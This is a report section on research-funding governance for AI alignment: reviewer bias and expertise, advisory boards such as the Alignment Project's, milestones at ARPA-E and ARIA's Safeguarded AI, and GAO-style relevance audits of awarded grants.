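The reviewer therefore applies a lower standard to related work but can also judge its quality more accurately. If the bias, B, is too large, the recommendation is uninformative and the committee should ignore it. The two effects can be distinguished in the data because bias helps every applicant in the reviewer's area, while expertise helps the strong applicants and hurts the weak ones.

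In an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), Li used records of almost 100,000 applications to separate expertise from bias. She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused relatedness with quality. Li instead compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of related reviewers but different numbers of related permanent members. Permanent members had similar scientific qualifications to temporary ones but more influence.

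Li also needed to measure the quality of the rejected applications. Researchers applying for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the work they describe, and many publish it even if they are not funded. She matched the titles of applications to papers that the same scientists published soon afterwards, too soon for the grant to have affected them, and used the papers' citations to measure quality.

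In the 2013 draft, each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation increase in quality. Having a related permanent member also made the committee over 50% more sensitive to an application's quality, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013). If NIH excluded closely related reviewers, the average quality of its funded projects would fall by around 3%, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

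Three per cent is a small net gain, and it concerns citations rather than relevance. A paper on image recognition in fog could collect far more citations than one on sandbagging. The study therefore supports using specialists to judge quality, but it is only weak evidence for using them to judge relevance. Bias may also do more damage when specialists judge relevance. An interpretability researcher who sincerely believes that interpretability is the key to alignment may pass weak projects in that area and fail good ones in game theory.

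The bias does not always favour the reviewer's own area. In an experiment with 2,130 random pairings of evaluators and proposals, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reports a study in which the harshest criticism often came from the reviewers who knew the field best. These reviewers may see flaws that others miss, or they may be hard on competitors. A trial registered in December 2025, *Causal Impact of Content-Aligned Expertise on Grant Peer-Review Predictive Performance*, concerns whether reviewers whose expertise matches a proposal are better at predicting how the research turns out. Until there is more such evidence, a funder should not assume that specialists will be either too kind or too strict.

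### Whether a small field can review itself

Critics of specialist panels have a stronger case in a field as small as alignment, where many of the qualified reviewers know the applicants, have worked with them or hope to apply to the same fund next year. The Alignment Project's expert advisers, as listed by UK AISI, include Yoshua Bengio, the founder of LawZero, which won a grant in the first round. They also include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, one of the organisations whose lists of problems UK AISI recommended to applicants. Neither connection is evidence of favouritism. The advisers' stated role is to guide the fund's direction and research focus, not to score applications, and UK AISI said it would take conflicts of interest into account from the first stage.

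A panel of insiders may treat "relevant" as "similar to what we already do". This is a greater danger than personal favours because it is harder to prevent, whereas a funder can stop people from judging their own collaborators. The panel would then report a high on-target share by its own standard while turning away the newcomers the call was meant to attract. Li worries about this even at NIH, which is far larger. She told the American Economic Association that people from outside a "clubby" field may decide not to enter it, an effect that her 3% figure does not include.

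Barring every reviewer with ties to applicants would probably do more harm in alignment than at NIH, which can often replace one neurologist with another who has no ties to the applicant. An alignment funder that excluded everyone close to the work might be left with reviewers who could not tell a test for deception from an ordinary accuracy test.

A better approach is to have alignment researchers judge only a proposal's relevance and to leave its technical quality to outside specialists. For example, a complexity theorist with no stake in alignment can judge whether a proposed proof is likely to work. Alignment researchers can then judge whether the proof would matter if it did, based on the funder's written purpose, and give the applicant a written reason. They would have less room to reward friends, whose proposals would still have to convince the outside specialists.

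The relevance panel should include some outsiders too. In the military programmes, consumers have a strong interest in progress against the disease but usually no laboratory to fund. Alignment research has no obvious equivalent. Engineers who monitor AI systems in use would know which safety results they could apply, but many work for AI companies with commercial interests in the research. Government staff who test models are another possibility, provided they don't also run the fund.

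Regular turnover would also help, though relevance panels have reason to change slowly because their members remember the programme's purpose. In the military programmes, about 21% of the scientists on programmatic panels changed each year, while about 48% of those on merit panels were new. Turnover among consumers on the programmatic panels was about 4%. A few members had served since their programme began, and the National Academies recommended term limits.

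An alignment funder could test how narrow its panel is by randomly selecting 50 rejected and 50 accepted applications, removing the names, and asking qualified people outside the panel's circle to judge their relevance against the same written purpose. If most disagreements concerned newcomers' proposals that the panel had rejected, the funder would have reason to examine how the panel judges newcomers, although the disagreements would not prove the panel wrong. The exercise would also give the funder rough estimates of s and f, the two error rates it needs to decide whether to work on a stricter panel or a better-aimed call.

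## Independent advisory boards

An independent advisory board reviews the direction of the whole programme. Its members look at the calls, the budget and the pattern of past awards, and tell the funder whether the programme still serves its reference purpose. A relevance panel can do little if the funder has widened its written purpose, because the panel judges proposals against that purpose. For example, if a call on deceptive models becomes a call on "trustworthy AI", a panel could correctly approve a project on recognising images in fog, and only a board would ask why the call had changed.

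Some advisory bodies, such as the programmatic panels in the US military's medical research programmes, set each year's priorities and then recommend awards. This keeps the awards consistent with the priorities, but people who recommended the awards are badly placed to notice that the awards have drifted.

### Power and independence

If a funder wants to widen its call from "deceptive models" to "trustworthy AI" and its advisory board disagrees, whether the call changes depends on how much power the board has.

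| Board's power, weakest first | What happens to the wider call |
|---|---|
| Lending names | The funder publishes it beside the members' names, perhaps without asking them |
| Advising in private | Members object, and the funder can ignore them without anyone knowing |
| Publishing advice | Applicants and co-funders can read the objection |
| Requiring a written reply | The funder also has to explain publicly why it is going ahead |
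| Withholding consent | The funder cannot issue the call until the board agrees |

Board members also need to be independent enough to use the power they have. If the programme's director appoints them and can drop them at will, a persistent critic may soon be removed. Fixed terms help, and so does having someone outside the programme appoint members.

Board members who hope for grants have a reason to support calls that suit their own work. A funder can bar them from applying, but barring their institutions too would exclude a whole university because one professor gives advice. A reasonable compromise is to bar the member's research group from applying and have the member leave any discussion that affects colleagues.

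Independence also requires the board to publish its advice. Members may speak more frankly in private, but then outsiders cannot tell whether the board objected or whether the funder listened.

### The Alignment Project's advisers

The Alignment Project has seven expert advisers. Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are computer scientists at universities. Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University, Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research.

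UK AISI describes the advisory board's remit in one sentence, saying its members will "guide the direction and research focus" of the fund. In July 2025, the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the project as "guided by" the board. By February 2026, the government was describing it as "led by" the same seven people. The published rules do not support the stronger wording. The application guidance gives the advisers no part in choosing projects, and UK AISI told applicants that a Selection Board Panel would make the funding decisions. It did not name the panel's members, so some advisers may sit on it.

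The fund's website, application documents and press releases do not disclose:

- who appoints the advisers, for how long, and who can remove them
- whether the advisers have met or given any advice
- what financial or professional interests they have declared
- whether the fund restricts grants to them or their institutions

Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) does not answer these questions either, since it mostly reprints the government's announcement.

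On the fund's website, the advisers have published only short endorsements. Lincoln calls approaches that seek provable guarantees of alignment "fundamentally appropriate", and Goldwasser, in otherwise similar wording, calls them "absolutely fundamental". On this evidence, the board has only the weakest power in the table, which is lending its members' names. It may well advise in private, but outsiders cannot check. For example, UK AISI did not say what the advisers thought when it backed away from a second round in 2026.

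UK AISI has published only one sentence on conflicts of interest, and it concerns the assessment of applications. This could stop Bengio from judging the application from his own organisation, LawZero, but it does not cover the advisers' stated job of guiding the research focus. An adviser who persuades a fund to emphasise one approach can help every team using that approach, including their own, without seeing any applications.

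An adviser can also have ties to a backer. Kolter joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and chairs its Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI Foundation). OpenAI later provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. Kolter was already advising the project by then, so nothing suggests that OpenAI's funding got him the seat. His experience of overseeing a developer's safety practices is useful to an alignment fund. But if the advisory board were asked whether the fund should study a weakness in OpenAI's methods, applicants would want to know whether he took part.

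The UK government has been more open about another group of AI experts, publishing principles and procedures for the panel that advises on an international report on AI safety. According to the government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the report can note dissenting views when panel members continue to disagree. The Alignment Project could easily adopt a similar rule.

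### Another funder's advisers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a private source of grants for AI safety, is clearer that its advisers have little power. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that the company behind the fund invited organisations to review 30–35 proposed grants and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. The company considers these opinions when it decides whether to object to a grant, but it does not have to follow them.

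| | Alignment Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | Seven people, all named | Nine organisations, four of them named |
| Subject of advice | Direction and research focus | Particular grants with disputed benefits and risks |
| Who chose them | Not disclosed | The company behind the fund |
| Links to grants | One adviser's organisation won a grant | The company had recommended funding for the organisations or worked with them |
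| Publication of advice | None | None, though people involved in recommending grants usually see the count of opinions |
| Power to block a grant | None stated | None |

The second body is called a board but works more like a review panel, because it considers grants one at a time. It is also a weak defence against drift. The company is most likely to object when a grant's risks seem to outweigh its benefits, so a project on recognising images in fog would probably pass as harmless.

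The company at first told people involved in recommending grants that the panel could approve or veto grants. It has since corrected this publicly and attributed the mistake to internal confusion about the panel's role. A written remit, agreed before anyone joined, would probably have prevented it.

### How the AIDS council's advice became rules

In November 2013 Francis Collins, then director of NIH, asked the Office of AIDS Research's advisory council which research should get priority for AIDS funding over the next three to five years. The NIH Office of AIDS Research's *Meeting Minutes* (2013) show that he wanted a four-to-six-page executive summary, with a draft by the spring. He also said the exercise could lead the office to oversee AIDS spending more actively.

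A working group of the council planned to start examining existing projects the next day. It delivered its report in May 2014 and presented it to Collins's own advisory committee in June. The group's priorities included preventing new infections, getting proven treatments to more people and training new researchers. Collins had warned that a "laundry list" of every possible programme would not be useful, but according to COSSA the group declined to rank its recommendations because it considered them interconnected.

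The group gave more specific advice on procedure, asking the office to decide what counts as AIDS research, review how it approves funding calls, and develop a policy on paying for part of a project with AIDS money. In August 2015 NIH issued official priorities for AIDS money, along with rules on excluded work and mixed projects of the kind the group had requested.

The advice was influential partly because Collins had asked for it and could act on it. The office also had unusual control over the money. It divided the AIDS budget among NIH's institutes and could move up to 3% of that budget, or about $90 million, between them during the year. It was already reviewing AIDS grants due to expire and withdrawing AIDS money from those it no longer considered a high priority. In 2014 it extended the review to every AIDS grant, and the working group settled disputes between the office and the institutes.

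Budget powers alone would probably not have been enough. NIH's AIDS research office already controlled the AIDS budget in 1996, yet an outside panel's request that year for a clear definition of AIDS research went unmet. By 2013, NIH's director was personally involved, automatic federal cuts had reduced AIDS research funding by about 5%, and critics in Congress were questioning AIDS research's share of the NIH budget. A single case can't show which of these factors mattered most.

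The council was not especially independent. Its executive secretary was the head of the office it advised, and many of its members worked in the field being funded. That may have made them reluctant to rank priorities, although their scientific reason was plausible. But the council streamed its meetings live and published minutes, and the working group set out its priorities in an article, *Focusing National Institutes of Health HIV/AIDS Research for Maximum Population Impact*, so anyone could compare the advice with the rules that followed.

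A government can use the same route from priorities to budgets to get the research it wants. In October 2026 the office released a plan that will guide NIH's HIV research until 2030. In *New US HIV research plan*, a critical article for the treatment charity HIV i-Base, Simon Collins (2026) reports that the plan favours work on delivering existing treatments over basic and clinical science. He quotes its statement that recommendations were "reviewed for alignment with administration priorities". This change was deliberate, so it isn't drift, but it shows why advisers should publish their advice before officials edit it.

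The 2015 result would be hard for an alignment fund to repeat. In the Alignment Project, for example, each backer may apply its own criteria, and no single office allocates all the money. Even if the project's advisers published excellent priorities, they would depend on a dozen or more organisations to follow them.

### When the government removes the advisers

On 15 April 2025 NSF dissolved 12 of its advisory committees. NSF's *Advisory Committees* cites President Trump's executive order on reducing the federal bureaucracy. According to an internal memo published by NASA Watch, the dissolved committees included the one for computer and information science and engineering, the field behind much of the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. The American Institute of Physics reported that five other committees survived because laws require them.

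In May, 89 former members of NSF advisory committees wrote to NSF and the congressional committees that oversee it. Their letter, published by NASA Watch as *Letter from American Scientists Regarding NSF Advisory Committees Dissolution* (2025), called the advisory committees vital sources of expertise and public accountability. The health department, which includes NIH, also disbanded 77 advisory boards in 2025, more than a quarter of its total, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*. It had closed two in fiscal 2024.

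A law that requires a board to exist does not necessarily protect its members. In 2026 the Trump administration removed all 22 members of the National Science Board, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). This board had the strongest power in the table above because the law gives it a role in approving NSF's budget. But several members said the White House budget office had already told NSF's leaders not to share spending details with them, according to Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration*. Without those details, the board could hardly use its power over the budget. A law creating an alignment board would therefore need to guarantee access to information and limit the grounds for removing members.

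It is not clear how losing the committees affected what NSF funds, because NSF has also terminated more than 1,700 grants and lost over 30% of its staff since early 2025.

### Advisers from a small field

Even a well-protected board may share the blind spots of the field it advises, because alignment researchers read the same papers and funders seek out the same well-known people. Bengio is also one of the six advisers named in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), a roughly $10 million call for work on how countries other than the US and China can make AI safer. Two funders with overlapping advisers are less likely to catch each other's mistakes, even if his advice to both funders is excellent.

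The Alignment Project chose seven advisers from several disciplines, which should help guard against drift. But its research agenda includes economic theory, and none of the advisers holds a post in economics. They might struggle to tell whether an economist had found a new way to control AI systems or had relabelled an old paper on incentives.

Some medical bodies limit the number of members with competing interests instead of banning them. A panel that wrote HIV treatment guidelines for NIH aimed to keep members with conflicts below half, and its co-chairs had no conflicts. In 2013 it had nearly met that goal, even though its field was far larger than alignment. An alignment board could set the same limit if it recruited some members from outside the field, such as accident investigators or specialists in testing safety-critical software. These members could not judge whether a new proof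 matters for deceptive models, but they could ask how a list of awards relates to the funder's written purpose and notice when the answer is vague.

Outsiders will not remove every disagreement, so the board should publish minority opinions. Staggered terms would also bring in new people gradually.

A small alignment fund probably does not need a board that can veto its calls. Members attached to the original agenda could use a veto to keep out problems that researchers discovered later. It is better to require the funder to answer the board in writing. Before each call, the board could publish a short letter saying whether the call's text still matches the reference purpose, and the funder would have to reply before opening applications. The funder could still overrule its advisers, but co-funders would see its reasons in time to withdraw their money.

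## Milestones and the power to stop or redirect projects

Funders use calls, panels and advisory boards mostly before a project starts. Some funders rely instead on a programme director who writes down what the programme is for, ties each project to milestones, and can cancel or redirect projects while they are running. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, calls the director's statement a thesis. The thesis serves as the reference purpose, but the director can rewrite it.

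Active programme management can catch drift that a funding call can't. Suppose a team wins money to study deception in language models and finds after a year that its tools also make chatbots faster. Under an ordinary grant, the team may be able to work on speed until the money runs out. A programme director who meets the team every quarter can ask why the experiments have changed and stop paying for the new ones.

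### How DARPA and ARPA-E work

The model comes from DARPA, the US defence research agency founded in 1958. Congress later copied it in ARPA-E, which funds energy research. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes how both agencies hire programme managers from universities, companies and government for a few years at a time. Each manager looks for a gap left by other funders and designs a programme to fill it. DARPA's managers can choose research teams without consulting outside reviewers, while ARPA-E's directors collect reviews but don't have to follow them.

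Many of the programmes have a numerical target. For example, ARPA-E's 2010 programme on grid batteries funded only ideas that could plausibly store electricity for $100 per kilowatt-hour. A manager can break a target like that into quarterly milestones, including "go/no-go" milestones that a team must meet to keep its funding.

Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits only missions that a funder can divide into measurable goals. They doubt it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, an NIH programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain, because nobody has a practical way to measure that understanding. An alignment programme that aimed to understand language models would have the same problem.

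Milestones may also push research towards whatever produces results soonest. Tony Tether, who ran DARPA from 2001 to 2008, made more use of go/no-go milestones and steered the agency towards military applications. The share of DARPA's funding that went to academics fell by half. The shift to military applications may explain that fall better than the milestones do, but the risk still matters to an alignment funder whose best ideas come from theorists.

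### What happened to Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI systems using mathematical proofs. For instance, a gatekeeper might let an AI running a power grid act only with a proof that the chance of a blackout stayed below a stated limit. ARIA hoped that showing this worked would build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through such gatekeepers.

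The programme had three technical areas. Researchers in the first would create languages and software for describing the world mathematically and checking proofs. Those in the second would use machine learning to help experts build the mathematical models and to train AI systems that others could verify. Those in the third would apply the results in safety-critical fields.

Dalrymple began adjusting the plan early. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), he brought forward the first call for applications so that users' needs could shape the tools, and reorganised the machine learning area around one large award. Nine teams were working on applications by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). For the machine learning award, according to *Funded projects* on ARIA's site, the agency paid up to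 five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

ARIA then cancelled that competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he had told colleagues he would probably select none of the applicants, because he now expected frontier models to gain many of the necessary capabilities anyway. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that he could stop it, but he agreed, and the chief executive approved.

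If the £18 million had been ring-fenced for machine learning, officials would have been under pressure to pick an applicant. ARIA could instead move the money to tooling, the programme's new name for the first area. The change hurt the applicants, who had spent months preparing for a competition that no longer existed.

ARIA next changed the applications area. It dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical projects, in which software controls physical systems such as power grids, but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, took over as director. The programme's second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, makes cybersecurity the initial focus of applications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* now lists eight cybersecurity projects worth £22 million, equivalent to more than a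 third of the programme's budget. They will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure.

### Drift or a response to faster progress

| Change | ARIA's reason | Judged by the original aim |
|---|---|---|
| First applications call brought forward (2024) | Users' needs should shape the tools | Same aim, new order |
| £18 million moved from machine learning to tooling (2025) | Frontier models would soon have many of the capabilities anyway | Same aim, new means |
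| Cyber-physical call dropped in favour of cybersecurity (2026) | AI had advanced faster than expected, and dangerous capabilities might become openly available | Partly a new aim |
| Gatekeeper consensus replaced by "societal resilience" (2026) | Timely international agreement had become less likely | New aim |

Moving the £18 million is the easiest change to defend, because a funder gains little by paying for something that AI companies are about to build. Dalrymple could point to public measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, and he said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. Later progress supports him. Ammann cites a 2026 test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The test is weaker evidence that general-purpose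 models can produce a trustworthy mathematical model of a power grid, which was one aim of the cancelled award.

The move to cybersecurity changed the aim as well as the means. Proving that the code on Android phones is secure protects people from attackers who use AI, but it does not make an AI system less likely to deceive its developers. ARIA says the core mission is still to build a mathematical toolkit, but in 2024 the toolkit was a means of building gatekeepers and persuading the world to use them. The cybersecurity projects also cover ways to contain AI agents, which is closer to that earlier aim.

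ARIA decided on and announced each change, so none of this is drift in the strict sense. The reasoning is also fairly sound. If anyone can obtain a dangerous model, a gatekeeper protects only against people who choose to use the gatekeeper, so it makes sense to strengthen the systems that might be attacked. Still, anyone who supported the programme for its original aim would find that a smaller share of the money now goes towards it.

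Outsiders can work this out because ARIA kept the original thesis online, archived its old calls and published an account of who cancelled the machine learning award and why. The change of aim is less well documented. Ammann refers readers to the 2025 interview for discussion of the changes, but Dalrymple does not mention international consensus in it. A smaller gap is that ARIA's list of funded projects marks several theory projects "closed", which could mean either that they finished on time or that ARIA ended them.

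The record would be more convincing if it included conditions set in advance. Ammann lists questions that she expects to revisit, such as whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, but does not say which answers would change the programme. A director could write, for example, "If a commercial model can pass this verification test by December, we will cancel the award." Outsiders could then tell whether the director had based the decision on the evidence or looked for evidence to justify it afterwards.

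### What ARPA-E's records show

The best figures on active management come from ARPA-E, which let Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney study its internal records for a National Academies review. ARPA-E's programme directors rate every project green, yellow or red each quarter. The National Academies' *ARPA-E's Internal Operations* reports what the directors did with the projects.

| Measure | Result |
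|---|---|
| Projects ended early | 25 of 440 |
| Projects with at least one milestone added or deleted | At least 45% |
| Quarters rated green, yellow and red | 55%, 38% and 7% |
| Red quarters followed by another red quarter | 66% |
| Average change in budget | $0.2 million more |
| Average change in length | Half a year longer |

ARPA-E changed projects often but rarely stopped them, even though the law requires its directors to recommend ending those that fail to meet expectations. It cancelled 25 projects, about 6% of the 440 that the National Academies describe as completed. Elsewhere, the Academies count only 234 completed projects, and if all 25 were among those, the rate would be 11%. In 2014 the agency's acting director said it had cancelled 18 of 362 projects, or 5%, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile*.

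Staff seem to have used their powers mainly to limit losses. *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that staff changed projects frequently, especially the timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong. Projects that staff had shortened or cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This suggests that staff picked out the weaker projects, though the cuts themselves may explain part of the difference.

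The directors also departed from reviewers' scores when choosing projects. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, analysed 1,216 proposals and 165 completed projects. If ARPA-E had funded the proposals with the highest average scores, 55% of those projects would not have been funded. If the directors had ignored the scores completely, the figure would have been closer to 69%. An extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by about 19 percentage points. Directors favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, even if other reviewers disliked them.

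The projects that reviewers would have rejected did about as well as the rest on early papers, patents and commercial activity. Directors also turned down some high-scoring proposals, and Goldstein and Kearney could not see what those would have achieved. The oldest projects had started only six years earlier.

Reviewers' scores for a proposal's impact on ARPA-E's mission and its technical merit predicted which proposals the directors chose. Scores for the team's qualifications and the management plan had little or no relationship to the directors' choices. Directors like these might well have chosen the hypothetical sandbagging tests over the higher-scoring fog project.

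But neither study measured whether projects stayed relevant after they started. The most common reason for ending a project early was that it had missed its milestones, and a team can miss milestones while working on the right problem. The ARPA-E figures therefore show that a public funder can routinely intervene in its projects, but not that intervening keeps a larger share of them on target. Alignment funders would also find it harder to copy the agency's methods because they have no measure equivalent to a battery's cost per kilowatt-hour.

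### Lighter conditions on payment

A funder without enough staff to manage every project can still attach conditions to its payments. In the Alignment Project, UK AISI pays teams monthly in arrears, after they submit reports based on their milestones. If a team changes direction halfway through, the funder should therefore still have about half the money. UK AISI may also hold check-in meetings, and at the end of a project it checks whether the team has delivered the agreed outcomes.

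UK AISI's guidance makes payment depend on submitting the report but does not say that a team must have met the milestone. This is fair to researchers whose experiments fail, but it protects the fund against drift only if someone checks the reports for relevance and the funding agreement lets UK AISI act on them. Payment in arrears is also hard on small nonprofits with little cash, though UK AISI may pay in advance in exceptional cases.

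Coefficient Giving set a different condition for Resolution, a nonprofit alignment institute led by Geoffrey Irving. The $160 million grant, announced in July 2026 according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), is the funder's largest for AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is the base and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and compute needs.

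These conditions stop Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computing power that Resolution can't use, but they don't measure relevance. If Resolution hired 40 excellent mathematicians who spent their time on a general-purpose theorem prover, it could meet its hiring goals and need more computing power without doing much for alignment.

Coefficient Giving appears to be relying mainly on the people it funds. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that when Coefficient Giving believes in a team, it wants to fund it generously. This approach is reasonable for Resolution, which was set up solely to work on alignment and so has less reason to drift than a university laboratory with several lines of research. As Resolution's only funder so far, Coefficient Giving also has considerable leverage, but it may not be able to use it until the grant comes up for renewal.

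### Milestones that measure the purpose

A milestone keeps a project relevant only if it measures progress towards the grant's purpose. Suppose a funder pays an interpretability team to find hidden aims in language models by studying their internal activity. The team might label "features", patterns of activity that seem to stand for something recognisable, such as a mention of money. Here are two milestones the funder could set.

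| | Bad milestone | Good milestone |
|---|---|---|
| By month 12, the team will | Label 10,000 features in an open model, with two people agreeing on 80% of the labels | Examine 20 models from an outside group, which has trained some of them to pursue a hidden aim, and say which ones those are |
| Could a team that had switched to explaining loan refusals meet it? | Yes | No |
| What a poor result would tell the funder | Labelling is harder than expected | The method may not find hidden aims |

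The team could meet the bad milestone every year without learning whether its method can find a hidden aim, even though the milestone is precise and easy to check and the labels might be useful.

The good milestone tests that directly. A team that tossed a coin for each of the 20 models would get 16 or more right only about 0.6% of the time, so a score of 16 would be hard to explain by luck. The funder should also ask someone to try the same task using only the models' written answers. If that person also gets 16 right, studying the models' internal activity has added nothing.

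The funder should pay the team for running the test, whether or not the detector works. The director and the team should then use the result to decide what to do next. If the detector does no better than chance, they can try another method or end the project early.

Even this milestone measures a stand-in for the real problem. A hidden aim that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training. The outside group can help by keeping its methods secret and changing them between rounds, so that the team can't tune its detector to one kind of planted aim.

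A good milestone can also be dropped during the project. After a bad quarter, the team might persuade the director to replace the hidden-aim test with the labelling task, which would make the project look healthy again. ARPA-E's staff often revised milestones, sometimes because the originals had been too ambitious, but the agency did not systematically record why, so an outsider can't tell whether a revision was a sensible correction or lowered the standard.

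### Relying on one director's judgement

Critics can fairly object that this model replaces many people's judgement with one person's. ARPA-E's programme directors formally only recommend projects, but staff told Goldstein and Kearney that the agency's head nearly always agrees. The share of projects that directors chose against the reviewers' ranking ranged from about 30% in one programme to 91% in another. Programmes differ in other ways, but an applicant's chances probably depended a good deal on the director. In alignment, a director who believes that only mathematical proofs can make AI safe could cancel good experimental work, sincerely believing it to be off target.

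Fixed terms limit the damage a director can do, and frequent changes of director don't seem to hurt projects much. At ARPA-E, 70% of projects changed directors at least once, and the National Academies found no evidence that this harmed them, though that finding covers milestones and patents, not relevance. A new director may notice drift that the previous one had stopped seeing, or may bring new enthusiasms.

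Politicians can also overrule a director and delay a project's funding, and good milestones do little to help the team when that happens. In 2017 the first Trump administration reviewed Energy Department funding, including ARPA-E's, from May to September. The review caused staffing and investment problems for projects, according to federal findings reported in SEJ's *Energy Department Review Led To Delays At Green Projects*.

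Separating decisions about projects from decisions about the thesis could limit one person's power while keeping the speed of the model. The director could change milestones and stop projects alone, as long as the thesis stayed the same. To change the thesis, the director would have to publish the reasons, the evidence and the amount of money affected, and wait a month for comments from an advisory board and any co-funders. Under this rule, Dalrymple could still have cancelled the machine learning award in a couple of conversations, which was the right speed with a deadline approaching. ARIA would have had to wait a month before replacing the gatekeeper aim with societal resilience, which is a short delay for a programme that runs until the end of 2027.

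## Relevance reviews after awards are made

A funder can use milestones to check whether one team is still working on the right problem. To find out how much of a whole programme's money has gone to that problem, the funder needs a relevance review, in which someone sorts the existing awards by whether they address the problem.

A relevance review needs three things to work as a safeguard. The funder has to publish its criteria, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the reviewers judged projects by the programme's purpose or by their own tastes. The reviewers have to come from outside the office that made the awards, because its staff have already judged every project relevant. A poor result has to have a consequence, such as the project losing the programme's funding when its grant comes up for renewal.

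### Nanotechnology research that wasn't about risk

Nanotechnology is the engineering of materials at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. Particles that small can get inside cells, so some US senators wanted to know whether federal agencies were studying the dangers as well as the uses. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates the agencies' work, reported that the agencies had spent $37.7 million in fiscal 2006, or 3% of federal spending on nanotechnology research, on research whose main purpose was to understand and address risks to health and the environment.

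GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) describes how Congress's auditors checked the figure. They examined all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as risk research. These agencies accounted for 96% of the money. The auditors judged each project from documents such as its abstract or grant application, discussed doubtful ones with the agency, and changed their verdict where the agency made a good case. They concluded that 22 projects, worth $6.5 million, were not mainly about risk.

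Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to solve environmental problems instead of studying whether it might cause them. Some NSF projects were developing better filters for water or gases, and others were looking for ways to clean up contaminated soil. This work is useful and shares much of its vocabulary with risk research, but a regulator can't learn from a study of how well a filter cleans a river what happens when particles from the filter wash into it. The same confusion can arise in AI safety. A team that uses a language model to predict bridge failures may make bridges safer without learning anything about whether the model itself is safe.

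The researchers don't seem to have relabelled their work. Until fiscal 2005, agencies could report such projects under a heading for environmental improvement. A new reporting scheme then dropped that heading, and programme managers moved the projects to the risk category because no other category fit better. Many of the 22 projects had begun under the old scheme. A more exact funding call or a stricter panel could not have prevented the error, because it came from the change in reporting categories.

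NSF funded 20 of the 22 misplaced projects, and those 20 made up 30% of the projects it had reported as risk research. The Environmental Protection Agency, NIH and NIST had no misplaced projects. NSF has a much broader mission than the Environmental Protection Agency, so it probably had more projects that touched on the environment without being about risk.

The official total also left out some risk research. Between 2004 and 2007, the Food and Drug Administration funded 15 projects on the safety of nanomaterials, including one on whether tiny particles in sunscreen pass through the skin. The total excluded them because the agency had no research budget and did not generally track its nanotechnology spending. Reviewers who read only the awards filed under a label will find those that don't belong there but miss relevant work filed elsewhere.

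GAO asked the White House science office to give agencies better guidance on what to report as risk research. The office broadly agreed but never issued any, and GAO closed the recommendation as "not implemented". The Initiative could not have made the agencies change either, since it has no authority over what they fund. The review had independent reviewers and a written definition, but agencies faced no consequences for ignoring the result.

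### Two similar figures that don't make a trend

Four years later, GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) reported almost the same percentage for projects funded in fiscal 2010. The two audits measured different things, so the similar percentages do not show that nothing had changed.

| | 2008 audit | 2012 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Year of funding | Fiscal 2006 | Fiscal 2010 |
| Agencies | Five | Seven |
| What counted as risk research | Work mainly meant to understand and address risks | Work mainly directed at impacts, plus risk assessment, management and mitigation |
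| GAO flagged a project if | It was not mainly about risk | It was not clear that it was mainly about risk |
| Projects flagged | 22 of 119 (18%) | 43 of 236 (18%) |
| Money flagged | $6.5m of $37.0m (18%) | $15.5m of $91.4m (17%) |
| NSF projects flagged | 20 of 66 (30%) | 20 of 49 (41%) |

The changes could have affected the result in opposite directions. The new test should have raised the percentage, because it is easier to flag a project for having an unclear purpose than for being plainly about something else. The longer definition may have lowered it by including more work on reducing risks. Limiting the 2012 figures to the original five agencies gives 34 projects out of 199, or 17%, but does not correct for the changes in definition and test.

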